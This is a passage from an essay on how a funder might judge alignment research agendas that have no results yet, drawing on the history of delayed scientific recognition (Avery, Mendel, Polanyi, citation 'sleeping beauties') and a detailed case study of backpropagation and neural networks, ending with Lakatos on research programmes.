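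Licensed use is the outcome in the table closest to a payoff in alignment, so 5% over about 20 years is a reasonable starting estimate. The 101 papers reported laboratory findings in leading journals, so an agenda that so far consists of a proposal probably has lower odds. A method with a working prototype may have better odds than the medical findings did, because it needs no clinical trials. If who does the work matters in alignment as it does in medicine, an agenda with researchers inside an AI company is more likely to get a proper test than one without.

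Tracking alignment agendas themselves would give a closer comparison. Someone could take a dated catalogue such as the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, write down what each agenda's proponents promised, and check every entry in 2030 and 2035. The results would come too late to help anyone decide this year. The list would also miss agendas abandoned before 2025, which would make the field look more successful than it has been.

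In the meantime, the funder should pick two or three reference classes by features that were visible at the start, before looking up how their members fared. The choice of class can determine whether the grant looks worth making. If success would be worth 50 times the cost of the grant, the grant breaks even at a 2% chance of success, so it is worth making if the class's success rate is 5% but not if it is 1%. When reasonable classes fall on both sides of the break-even point, more history will not settle the question, and the funder has to find out why this particular agenda has no results yet.

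## Finding out why an idea is being ignored

Supporters of an agenda without results can say that it is ahead of its time, but this explains nothing if it only means that nobody has taken up the work yet. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent tried to give the phrase a definite meaning in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what scientists generally accept at the time. By this definition, a discovery can be premature even if everyone in the field has heard of it.

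### Avery and Mendel

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. They worked with two strains of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. One strain makes a smooth capsule that protects it from an animal's defences, and the other is a mutant that no longer makes one. When the team added an extract of the first strain to the second, some of the mutants started making capsules again. Avery purified the active ingredient and showed that it was DNA.

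According to Stent, geneticists knew about this result and did not distrust it, but they could do little with it. In 1950 some of the most eminent geneticists wrote 20 essays for their field's fiftieth anniversary. Only one essay gave Avery more than a passing mention, and its author, from Avery's own institute, doubted that the active ingredient was pure DNA.

Stent blames biologists' mistaken belief that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order along its whole length. A molecule that repetitive could not store information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary from one organism to another. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

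Even the neglect of Avery's work has a rival explanation. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, note that a critic named Wyatt attributed the neglect to purely technical reasons. If he was right, geneticists were waiting more for better experiments than for a new way of thinking about DNA.

Gregor Mendel's pea experiments are a more famous case but a harder one to interpret. He published them in 1866, and biologists took them up only around 1900. Stent argues that in the 1860s nobody could connect separate units of heredity to known anatomy or physiology, and that biologists weren't used to statistics. By 1900 they had watched chromosomes separate as cells divide, which gave the units a physical basis, and statistics had become common in biology.

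Historians dispute much of this story, and *O trabalho de Mendel* (Batisteti, Araújo and Caluzi, 2010) reviews the debate. The journal that published Mendel's paper went to about 120 addresses abroad, and Milo Keynes lists a dozen publications that mentioned the paper before 1900. Michael MacRoberts replies that posting a journal does not show that anyone opened it. He blames Mendel's isolation for the neglect, since there is no evidence that Mendel tried to contact other scientists during his eight years of experiments. Elizabeth Gasking thinks naturalists saw the work as irrelevant to the origin of species, the problem they cared about. Augustine Brannigan thinks specialists in plant hybrids saw it as confirming results they already had.

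Frederic Holmes asks what Mendel actually discovered. Mendel's paper does not mention genes or state that heredity comes in particles, and MacRoberts argues that Mendel's successors formulated the laws of heredity after 1900. If so, biologists spent part of the 34-year lag developing a new idea, and only the rest was a delay in recognising an old one. Batisteti and colleagues conclude that we can hardly call Mendel's work, or anyone else's, premature, because so many factors affect how scientists receive research. That seems too strong for Avery's work, because the belief that hindered its acceptance and the experiments that dispelled that belief are both documented.

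### Can anyone recognise prematurity at the time?

Ernest Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002) collects responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers, who did not reach agreement. One contributor, Elihu Gerson, objects that the idea of prematurity is useless until long after the event, because nobody can tell whether a discovery is premature, badly formulated or irrelevant without knowing whether somebody later found a way to interpret it. Batisteti and colleagues report that one philosopher declined to attend the conference behind the book for a similar reason. He thought the label depends on knowing what happened next, and historians consider it a mistake to judge the past by present knowledge.

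Stent had answered this objection in 1972 with examples from his own time. Some psychologists had reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from a trained one, or by feeding it the extract. They took this to show that large molecules such as RNA store memories. Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiments, and few neurophysiologists even tried. Stent called the claim premature "whether true or false", because no reasonable chain of inference connected it to what people knew about the brain.

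His answer works, but it gives supporters of a neglected idea little reason to think the idea is right. Prematurity explains why scientists ignore wrong ideas as well as it explains why they ignore some correct ones. In 1948 a geneticist could see that Avery's result did not fit the accepted chemistry, and in 1972 a neurophysiologist could see that memory transfer did not fit the accepted picture of the brain. Neither could tell from the poor fit whether the claim was true.

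Stent thought scientists should usually ignore premature claims, because otherwise false leads would overwhelm them. That policy is sensible for a field with thousands of claims to deal with, but the funder in year ten has only one agenda to judge, and checking its main result may cost far less than another five years of salaries.

### Five causes of delay

A sound idea may go unused for five reasons. It may lack a link to accepted knowledge, it may lack a complementary input, its audience may be in the wrong field, people may actively resist it, or there may be too little demand for it. The funder should find out which reason applies, because waiting helps much more with some than with others.

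Crawford (2022) used to wonder why navies did not send messages with flags until the late 1700s, since the method is simple and fleets had an obvious need for it. He then learned that sailors could not make out the flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes. A sailor could have found this out earlier by testing the flags at close range and then moving the ships apart. When an idea lacks a complementary input, it tends to work on a small scale or under artificial conditions and to fail outside them. In that case, it makes sense to wait without paying a full team in the meantime. The funder can write down what is missing and check each year whether it has become available.

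Avery and his colleagues described the obstacle in their own paper, where they wrote that if their result held up, DNA must have some biological specificity whose chemical basis nobody yet knew. A careful reader in 1944 could have worked out that progress depended on the chemistry of DNA, and could have seen the importance of Chargaff's measurements when they appeared. Stent, who joined a leading research group on bacterial viruses in 1948, later wondered how his career would have gone if he had drawn the right conclusion from Avery four years before Hershey and Chase. When an idea conflicts with an accepted belief, it may be better to pay someone to test the belief than to extend the stalled agenda. But if the agenda's supporters cannot name the belief, they have no good reason to call their work premature.

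Some ideas reach readers who have no use for them. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary on the social network of a small group that split up. Hardly anyone noticed the paper for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's group to test a method they were developing for finding communities within networks, and the paper became important in network science.

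In cases like this, people ignore the work rather than criticize it, and its value does not depend on the field that published it. Zachary's data were useful to anyone with a method for dividing up networks, whether or not they cared about anthropology. Giving the same readers more time achieves little. It is quicker to show the work to people in several other fields and ask whether it solves a problem they have. Even asking other fields might have failed in 1977, because network science took shape only around 2000.

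Scientists also reject ideas that they have read and understood. In 1961 Bernard Barber published examples of such resistance. According to Mir and Ausloos's summary, he attributed it to professional specialisation, the discoverer's standing and clashes with fashionable science. Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which he published between 1914 and 1916, met resistance because of such a clash. Polanyi assumed that the force on a gas molecule depends only on the molecule's position and not on other molecules nearby. Physicists had just discovered how important electrical forces are in holding matter together, and they could not reconcile an electrical attraction with his assumption. Polanyi had strong experimental evidence, but leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous. He believed that defending it would have ended his career if he had not also published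 more acceptable work.

Stent treats Polanyi's theory as another premature discovery, though *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* lists it among the "disputable cases". Prematurity may account for the delay up to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics gave physicists a new theory of the forces between molecules and removed their objection. But scientists did not rediscover Polanyi's work until the 1950s, and the later delay owed more to the theory's bad reputation. Resistance is the likely cause when critics keep dismissing an idea after their stated reason has gone, or when researchers have to hide their interest in it to protect their careers. Waiting is a slow way to overcome resistance, so the funder would do better to pay someone with no stake in the dispute to run a test. Resistance alone does not show that an idea is right, and Polanyi thought that science needs a strong presumption against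 claims that contradict the accepted view.

Crawford argues that an invention must meet two conditions. It must be technically possible, which includes being reliable enough for practical use, and somebody must want it at a price that covers its cost. He thinks movable type in Korea, which predated Gutenberg's press, failed to meet the second condition. When demand is the problem, people who could use the idea see it working and still do not adopt it. More research then helps only if it makes the idea cheaper or better. Otherwise, the wait depends on a change in what people want. For example, an AI company might leave a working alignment method unused because it makes a model slower, and a new law or a serious accident could lead the company to adopt it within months.

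An idea may face several of these obstacles, and removing one helps little while another remains. Crawford expects a delay even after both of his gates are open, because people still have to think of the idea, find time and money for it, and work through failed attempts. He considers a wait of many years normal, even for a recent invention, so the funder should not expect results as soon as a missing input arrives.

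Crawford also writes that he cannot immediately think of a gap in the history of invention that his model fails to explain. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because anyone who knows how a story ended can usually find a missing part or a missing market. The funder can test a diagnosis more strictly by writing it down while the obstacle is still there. If navies get telescopes and still ignore the flags after a reasonable time, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

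### When the idea is wrong

A wrong idea can look much like a neglected one. It may conflict with accepted knowledge, attract ridicule and find few users, and its supporters can blame all of this on any of the five causes.

One way to tell whether an ignored idea is wrong or just early is to check whether other people can reproduce the basic finding or confirm it with a different test, even if nobody can explain it. Hershey and Chase's experiment with viruses pointed to DNA as the genetic material, as Avery's had, whereas other researchers struggled to reproduce the reported transfer of memories between animals. A single failed attempt proves little, because the experiment may be difficult, but an agenda whose main finding nobody else can reproduce has a more serious problem than bad timing.

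It also helps to ask what result would favour the idea over its rivals. Stent drew this lesson from an argument he heard in 1948 between two biologists over extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to gain information without the senses. One wanted to look for ESP with beams of molecules, and the other refused even to discuss it. Stent later settled the matter with an argument from the philosopher C. West Churchman. Without a hypothesis about how ESP works, nobody can decide whether an observation is evidence for ESP or for something else, so more observations would not have persuaded anyone. An alignment agenda is in the same position if its supporters cannot name an intermediate result to look for. That explains why it is being ignored, and waiting will not help until they can name one.

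### Measuring delayed recognition

Citation records let researchers study neglect without relying on a few famous stories. Van Raan identified his sleeping beauties by setting citation thresholds. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) uses the same approach. A paper counts as a sleeping beauty if it averages at most one citation a year while asleep and then at least five a year for the next five years. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a paper that averages 4.9 citations a year after waking is excluded no matter how long it slept.

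Ke and colleagues avoid thresholds with a score they call the beauty coefficient, B. They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

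B = Σ (L(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)), for t = 0 to m

L(t) = c(0) + t × (c(m) − c(0)) / m

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, m is the peak year and L(t) is the height of the line.

Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by two citations a year, so the gaps in years 0 to 9 are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each is divided by 1, the gap in the peak year is zero, and the total is 90. If the citations had risen steadily from 0 to 20, they would have followed the line exactly and B would be 0. Other invented histories show what the score rewards:

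| Citations before the peak | Peak | B |
|---|---|---|
| None in years 0–9 | 20 in year 10 | 90 |
| Two a year in years 0–9 | 20 in year 10 | 40.5 |
| Steady rise from zero | 20 in year 10 | 0 |
| None in years 0–9 | 40 in year 10 | 180 |
| None in years 0–18 | 20 in year 19 | 180 |

Two citations a year are enough to cut the score by more than half. The last two papers have the same score, although one waited nearly twice as long, because the score rises with both a longer wait and a higher peak. Someone who wants to know how long recognition took therefore needs the dates as well as the score.

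Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2004. According to Mir and Ausloos, the pair examined about half a million papers from 1980 and found that nearly all significant research was well cited within three to five years. The two findings are compatible, because delay can vary continuously and still be short for most papers. Ke and colleagues also found that the vast majority of papers had low B scores.

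A 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich had the highest score, and it began to be cited much more often in 2002. The top 15 also include the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, which began to be cited much more often in 1994. Einstein was already famous in 1935, so an author's obscurity cannot explain every delay.

Many of the strongest cases became important outside the discipline that published them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, a much higher share than ordinary papers did. This fits the idea that some work is neglected because it first reaches the wrong audience. But the citations do not show whether outsiders could have used the work earlier or whether their field first had to develop, as happened with Zachary's paper.

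A paper can also start to attract many citations long after its idea has proved useful. Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations in 1955, and by Ke's account the paper was rarely cited for almost 50 years. But by 1970 he owned a working index, which Mir and Ausloos describe as the only citation database then available. Anyone who judged his proposal by its citations would have called it neglected while other people were already using the index.

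### Looking for early signs

The beauty coefficient cannot identify a sleeping beauty before it wakes. A paper with no citations so far scores 0, whether or not it later becomes famous. Ke and colleagues add that existing citation models do not predict late recognition either, because in all of them a paper that isn't cited early never gathers many citations.

Patents may offer an earlier sign. Van Raan and Winnink found that patents cited a growing share of medical sleeping beauties before other scientists noticed them. They also found that citations to these papers tended to rise slightly before they jumped. Both findings come only from papers that eventually gained attention, so they do not show how often the same signs appear in papers that never do.

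This matters because few neglected papers wake, only about 1 in 1,000 in the medical study. If a sign appeared in half of the papers that will wake and in 1% of those that will not, it would pick out 50 papers that will wake and about 1,000 that will not from a pool of 100,000 neglected papers. About 95% of the papers it picked out would therefore not wake. The sign would still be useful for choosing which papers to read, since it would raise the odds from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

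The nearest equivalent to an early patent citation for an alignment agenda would be engineers using one of its techniques before other researchers take an interest. The funder can ask the team for examples, then ask the engineers whether the technique helped.

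## Testing the diagnosis on backpropagation and neural networks

The history of neural networks is a good test of the five causes of delay because historians have interviewed many of the people involved and nearly every step has a date. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. People show the network examples and adjust the weights until it mostly gives the right answers, instead of writing rules for it.

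Backpropagation is a method for working out those adjustments. To reduce a network's error, the trainer needs to know how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The obvious way to find out is to nudge one weight and run the network again. But a network with 18,629 weights, a large one by the standards of 1986, would need 18,629 extra runs for a single round of adjustments. Backpropagation gets all of these numbers from one forward run and one backward calculation of about the same cost. It starts with the error at the output and goes back one layer at a time:

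δ_j = f′(s_j) × Σ w_jk δ_k, summed over the units k in the next layer

Here s_j is the total input to unit j, and δ_j is how much the error changes when s_j changes slightly. The function f turns a unit's input into its output, f′ is the slope of f, and w_jk is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit k. The effect of any weight w_jk on the error is then δ_k multiplied by the output of unit j.

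The formula is the chain rule from calculus, applied repeatedly, and it only works if f has a slope. The units in early networks jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Their slope was undefined at the jump and zero everywhere else, so the calculation would have given nothing useful.

### From the perceptron to AlexNet

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. His Mark I machine received images through a grid of 400 photocells. Only its last layer learned, while the connections in the first layer were random and fixed. In 1962 he tried to train both layers by sending errors backwards, which he called "back-propagating" error correction. But he had to rely on rules of thumb, because he could not calculate what the units in the middle should be doing. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff could not solve the same problem with a similar machine.

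In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with one trainable layer cannot do certain simple tasks. The best-known example is XOR, telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

Another field already had most of the mathematics for training several layers. Control theorists were using closely related calculations by the early 1960s, according to Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014). Seppo Linnainmaa apparently gave the first explicit and efficient version for networks of any shape in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long computations and did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and Liu finds in an online history of backpropagation that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

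Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation for neural networks around 1971. By his own account, his thesis committee first doubted that it would work, then, when he simplified it, told him it was too trivial for a Harvard PhD. He got his doctorate in 1974 by applying the method to a political scientist's model of nationalism, and did not publish its use for neural networks until the early 1980s. The story comes mostly from Werbos, who has a stake in the credit, but Minsky supports part of it, recalling in an interview that somebody had brought him the idea and that he had thought it impractical.

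David Rumelhart rediscovered the method in 1982, unaware of Werbos's work. His 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues applied it to a network that read handwritten digits. They borrowed the network's layout, in which the same small pattern detectors scan the whole image, from Kunihiko Fukushima's 1979 Neocognitron.

Interest in neural networks fell again in the 1990s, and most computer vision researchers came to prefer hand-designed features with a simpler learning method on top. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme under Hinton that brought together some of those who had stayed with neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs from 1,000 categories. The right label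 was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

### How long the lag was

If AlexNet is the payoff, the lag was 26 years from the 1986 paper, 38 from Werbos's thesis or 42 from Linnainmaa's. None of these starting points is wrong, but AlexNet is a questionable endpoint. People had wanted neural networks to recognise patterns since Rosenblatt's time, and one was doing so commercially long before 2012. In 1998 LeCun and three colleagues reported that American banks had been using their network to read cheques since 1996, at several million a day.

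| Lag starts | Years to cheque reading (1996) | Years to AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | 38 | 54 |
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | 26 | 42 |
| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | 22 | 38 |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 10 | 26 |

The cheque reader is a closer comparison for an alignment agenda than AlexNet, because it was a first practical use, while AlexNet marks the point when researchers across the field changed their minds. An agenda could make AI systems safer long before most researchers accepted it.

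### Why it took until the 1980s to train several layers

The usual explanation is that the book *Perceptrons* killed neural network research. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) says the book triggered the first "AI winter", a long slump in funding and research, and that Rosenblatt's death in 1971 made matters worse.

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the participants and found that the field was in crisis by about 1965. By the time Minsky and Papert's book came out in 1969, Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped when its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, but an official at his main funder, the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. The book's arguments had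 been circulating for years, and Olazaran calls it the "last push".

The book's proofs also did not cover networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes that reading to the success of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. Supporters of symbolic AI had the funding and the positions, and the reading made their approach look like the only serious one.

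Minsky and Papert disputed their part in the story. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert compares the standard history to a fairy tale in which he has a role. He also pointed out that more than half of the book was favourable to perceptrons. Minsky told Olazaran that the field had lacked good ideas and he didn't know what its researchers would have done with more money. But in 1981, before neural networks became popular again, Minsky said that the book put a stop to papers on perceptrons, so his later account deserves some suspicion.

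A better objection to Olazaran's study is that he assumes technical superiority is something scientists agree on when a controversy ends, so it cannot explain why the controversy ended. This assumption helps him show that people read too much into the book, but makes it hard for him to say whether perceptrons could have gone further in 1970. One of his own sources, Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, said that a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

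Funding cuts explain even less. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt lost his grants, and a colleague blamed the amendment. But The Open University notes that the cuts hit almost every kind of AI that relied on US government money. They may explain Rosenblatt's difficulties, but not why neural networks fared so much worse than symbolic AI. The slump was milder in Europe, where neural network research with links to psychology and neurobiology stayed fairly strong.

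Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for this period too. Papert said that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease" because they ran on small computers. He was criticizing how small the problems were, but if he was right, computers did not hold up the first demonstrations. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Papert's claim seems more accurate, because Werbos had the method running on real political data by 1974.

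Researchers lacked a way to train several layers, and a mistaken belief about the brain helped keep them from finding one, much as an accepted belief had stood in the way of Avery's work on DNA. Werbos told Minsky that they could train several layers by using units with a slope. He remembers Minsky replying that everybody knew a neuron produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos had brought a textbook with recordings of real neurons, which fire in bursts of varying strength.

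The belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu ranks it second among his guesses, after bad luck. Researchers also distrusted any method that improved a network by small steps, because they expected it to get stuck at a poor solution where every small change made things worse. Hardly anyone was still working on neural networks, and even people who liked them turned Werbos away. Stephen Grossberg, one of the few who worked on them throughout the 1970s, told him that his idea was either wrong or already done.

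### Why success took another 26 years

The method was famous after 1986, so the remaining delay must have other causes. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes most of this delay to computers. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her argument is about the kind of computer as well as its speed. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another and fetches data through a single channel, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that could all happen at once. Some groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited symbolic AI better, and those for neural networks cost too much to develop without a consumer market. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that a special design soon lost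 its advantage. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers sold for video games and films, solved the problem. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software was a smaller obstacle. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logic and made neural networks awkward to write. Tools designed for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

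The most useful evidence on what was missing comes from a 2010 experiment described in Schmidhuber (2013), *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*. His group used GPUs to train a standard network with ordinary backpropagation. The network misclassified 0.35% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, which was a record at the time. The algorithm was decades old and the group used none of the newer training tricks, so most of the improvement presumably came from faster hardware.

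Data also mattered. Schmidhuber's group gave the network more examples to learn from by adding distorted copies of the training images. With almost no distortion, plain backpropagation had an error of 0.95%. AlexNet learned from over a million labelled photographs, and no such collection existed in the 1990s.

Researchers had also lacked training techniques for networks with many layers. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter worked out why these networks learned so badly. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by f′ at every layer, and for the S-shaped function that was then usual, f′ is never more than 0.25. Unless large weights compensate, ten layers can shrink the signal to 0.25^10, about a millionth of its original size, and the first layers barely learn. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that avoided this problem in networks that process sequences.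 In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained a network's layers on unlabelled data before using backpropagation. This pretraining drew people back to the subject, but neither the 2010 record nor AlexNet used it, so it may have helped the field's reputation more than its results.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The claim that unsuitable hardware held an idea back is more convincing for neural networks, because researchers were already arguing in the 1980s, before the approach succeeded, that it needed massive parallel computing. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^15 operations a second, roughly 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. Olazaran reports that Sejnowski noted the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, $3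 million would buy enough computing power to match the brain by 2015.

AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, far less computing power than Sejnowski had thought necessary. But he had identified computing power as the missing input and estimated how much was needed and when it might be available, so a funder could have checked his forecast every year.

Before 1986, the field lacked an idea that other people had already found, and a modest effort might have saved a decade. From 1986 to 2012, it mainly lacked computing power and data, and extra money for neural network research would have done little to make those available sooner.

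### Results in the lean years

Neural networks were unfashionable for long periods, but researchers kept producing results:

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 1960s onwards | Widrow uses single trainable units in antennas and to remove noise from telephone lines |
| 1974 | Werbos uses backpropagation to fit a political forecasting model |
| 1986 | Sejnowski's NETtalk learns to pronounce English text |
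| 1989 | LeCun's network reads handwritten digits |
| 1996 | Banks begin using a neural network to read cheques |
| 1997 | LSTM networks learn tasks that earlier networks could not |
| 2006 | A network trained by backpropagation sets a record on MNIST |
| 2009 | LSTM networks win three handwriting contests |
| 2011 | A network on GPUs makes half as many errors as people in reading traffic signs |

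NETtalk is the clearest intermediate result on the list, because people with a rival view had predicted that it would fail. Critics with a background in statistics told Sejnowski that a network with 18,629 weights would memorise its examples and do badly on new words, but it did well on them. The contests of 2009 and 2011 are also strong evidence, because the organisers kept the test data secret and competitors could not tune their programs to it.

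Neural network research produced far fewer results before 1986. Widrow's devices worked, but they did not show that anyone could train a network with several layers, which the wider agenda depended on. Werbos's forecasting model showed that backpropagation worked, but almost nobody interested in neural networks knew about it. When someone cites this history to defend an agenda with no results, the relevant comparison is with neural networks in the 1970s, because from 1986 onwards the field produced results every few years.

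### What judges could have concluded in 1975, 1995 and 2005

Someone judging neural networks in 1975 would have had 17 years of perceptron research to look back on. Minsky and Papert had proved that one trainable layer was not enough, several capable groups had failed to train more, and most of them had left the field. Symbolic AI seemed to be doing better. The judge would probably not have heard of Werbos. That spring, Werbos gave his thesis to Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition and was as well placed as anyone to see its value. Kanal let it get buried under other papers, and later wondered whether he would have noticed it if the title had mentioned neural networks.

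On that evidence, it was reasonable to refuse money for bigger perceptrons, but not to conclude that neural networks could not work, because nobody had shown that about networks with several trainable layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had written in 1970 that their potential was "still mostly unexplored", and Minsky and Papert had called the question important. The best decision would have been to pay one or two people to work on it, since both sides had identified the same open problem and a grant would have cost very little compared with what Rosenblatt wanted for his machines.

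By 1995 the evidence was much better. Networks trained by backpropagation could read digits and pronounce words, but they were slow and, for reasons Hochreiter had explained, got worse when researchers added many layers. Success on small problems and failure on larger ones suggested that a complementary input was missing. A judge could reasonably have kept funding a few groups and moved most of the money elsewhere. The judge should also have written down a test for later, such as whether errors kept falling as networks and training sets grew. Lenat's Cyc project was in a worse position that year, because it had passed its own target for handwritten rules without the promised change.

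The judge in 2005 had the hardest decision. Nineteen years after the 1986 paper, most vision researchers had lost interest and no deep network had yet won an official contest. But banks had been relying on a neural network for nine years, computing had become about 100 times cheaper since 1995 at Sejnowski's rate, and researchers had just begun to run neural networks on GPUs. A judge who asked only whether neural networks had become dominant would have closed the programme seven years before AlexNet. Running the 1995 test on the new hardware might have produced a result like Schmidhuber's several years early. On this evidence, it was reasonable for CIFAR to support a small group and for another funder to spend most of its money on methods that were then performing better.

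These judgements are easier today than they were at the time, because we know which results turned out to matter. In 1983 Hinton helped invent a learning method for the Boltzmann machine, another kind of neural network, and he still called it the nicest piece of theory he would ever do. The method seemed able to train several layers, and it had a clearer basis in probability than backpropagation. But it was far too slow, and backpropagation overtook it. A funder in 1984 who had a small budget for neural networks and asked the leading expert for advice would probably have chosen the Boltzmann machine over backpropagation.

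### What carries over to alignment

Hinton's change of mind is perhaps the most useful part of the story for a funder. When Rumelhart described backpropagation to him in 1982, Hinton gave several reasons why it would not work, then spent more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines. When he wanted to try backpropagation properly, his students refused to program it because they thought its units were biologically unrealistic. According to Liu's history, he wrote the program himself in a weekend. He thought it had failed, because the weights did not look the way he expected, until he saw that the error was zero. His program was a better guide to whether backpropagation worked than three years of expert argument had been. A funder who hears a convincing case for or against an alignment idea should first find out whether anybody has tried a small version of it.

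The funder should also pay for a search of neighbouring fields. Control theorists had most of backpropagation two decades before neural network researchers used it, and a careful reader of both literatures could have made the connection. An alignment team stuck on one problem for years may also be missing a method that another field already has, and hiring an outside mathematician for a few months costs much less than funding the agenda for another five years.

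People can also misjudge an alignment method because of hardware. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers, the design behind most large language models, could hold back alternatives that might be better in the long run. If an alignment method requires an unusual kind of network, poor early results may reflect the hardware more than the idea. Poor hardware support is still a serious problem for the method, because AI companies are unlikely to give up their fastest systems to use it.

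Other features of the case do not carry over to alignment. Neural network researchers had a task that anyone could score. A program either read a digit correctly or it didn't, and researchers could settle an argument quickly by running a contest with secret test data. Alignment has no comparable error rate, because a system can give good answers in every test without pursuing what its developers intend. Alignment researchers can still set measurable tasks, but success at them is less conclusive, so a weak agenda could survive longer than a weak method of reading digits.

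Neural networks also benefited from an industry that was improving computers for its own reasons, so their supporters could wait for the computing power they lacked. Debate may be in a similar position, since AI companies are making models better at arguing without help from alignment researchers. But the same progress shortens the time left for alignment research to pay off, a pressure that people building neural networks to read cheques did not face. Agent foundations cannot count on similar outside help, because no industry is producing the theory it lacks as a by-product of other work.

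Dropping neural networks in the 1970s also did less lasting damage than dropping an alignment agenda might. David Parker and LeCun each developed versions of backpropagation in 1985, independently of Rumelhart's group, so the field would have had it by the late 1980s even without Rumelhart. Alignment has so few researchers that we cannot count on someone rediscovering an abandoned idea.

Neural networks also had no deadline to meet. If an alignment agenda had a deadline 15 years away and progressed as backpropagation did after 1986, its equivalent of the cheque reader would arrive five years early and its equivalent of AlexNet 11 years late. The funder should therefore ask the team what narrow use its work could have within ten years, and whether that use alone would justify the grant.

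## Standards for continuing without results

Neural networks fell far short of their supporters' hopes in both 1975 and 1995. They were easier to judge in 1995, because by then NETtalk had done what its critics said it could not. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a general standard for unfinished research on this kind of success.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Scientists rarely drop a theory as soon as a fact contradicts it, and Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, thought they were often right not to. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, could not fully explain the moon's motion when he published it. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. An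 astronomer who finds a planet away from its predicted position keeps the law of gravity and supposes that the atmosphere bent the light or that an unknown planet is pulling on the observed one.

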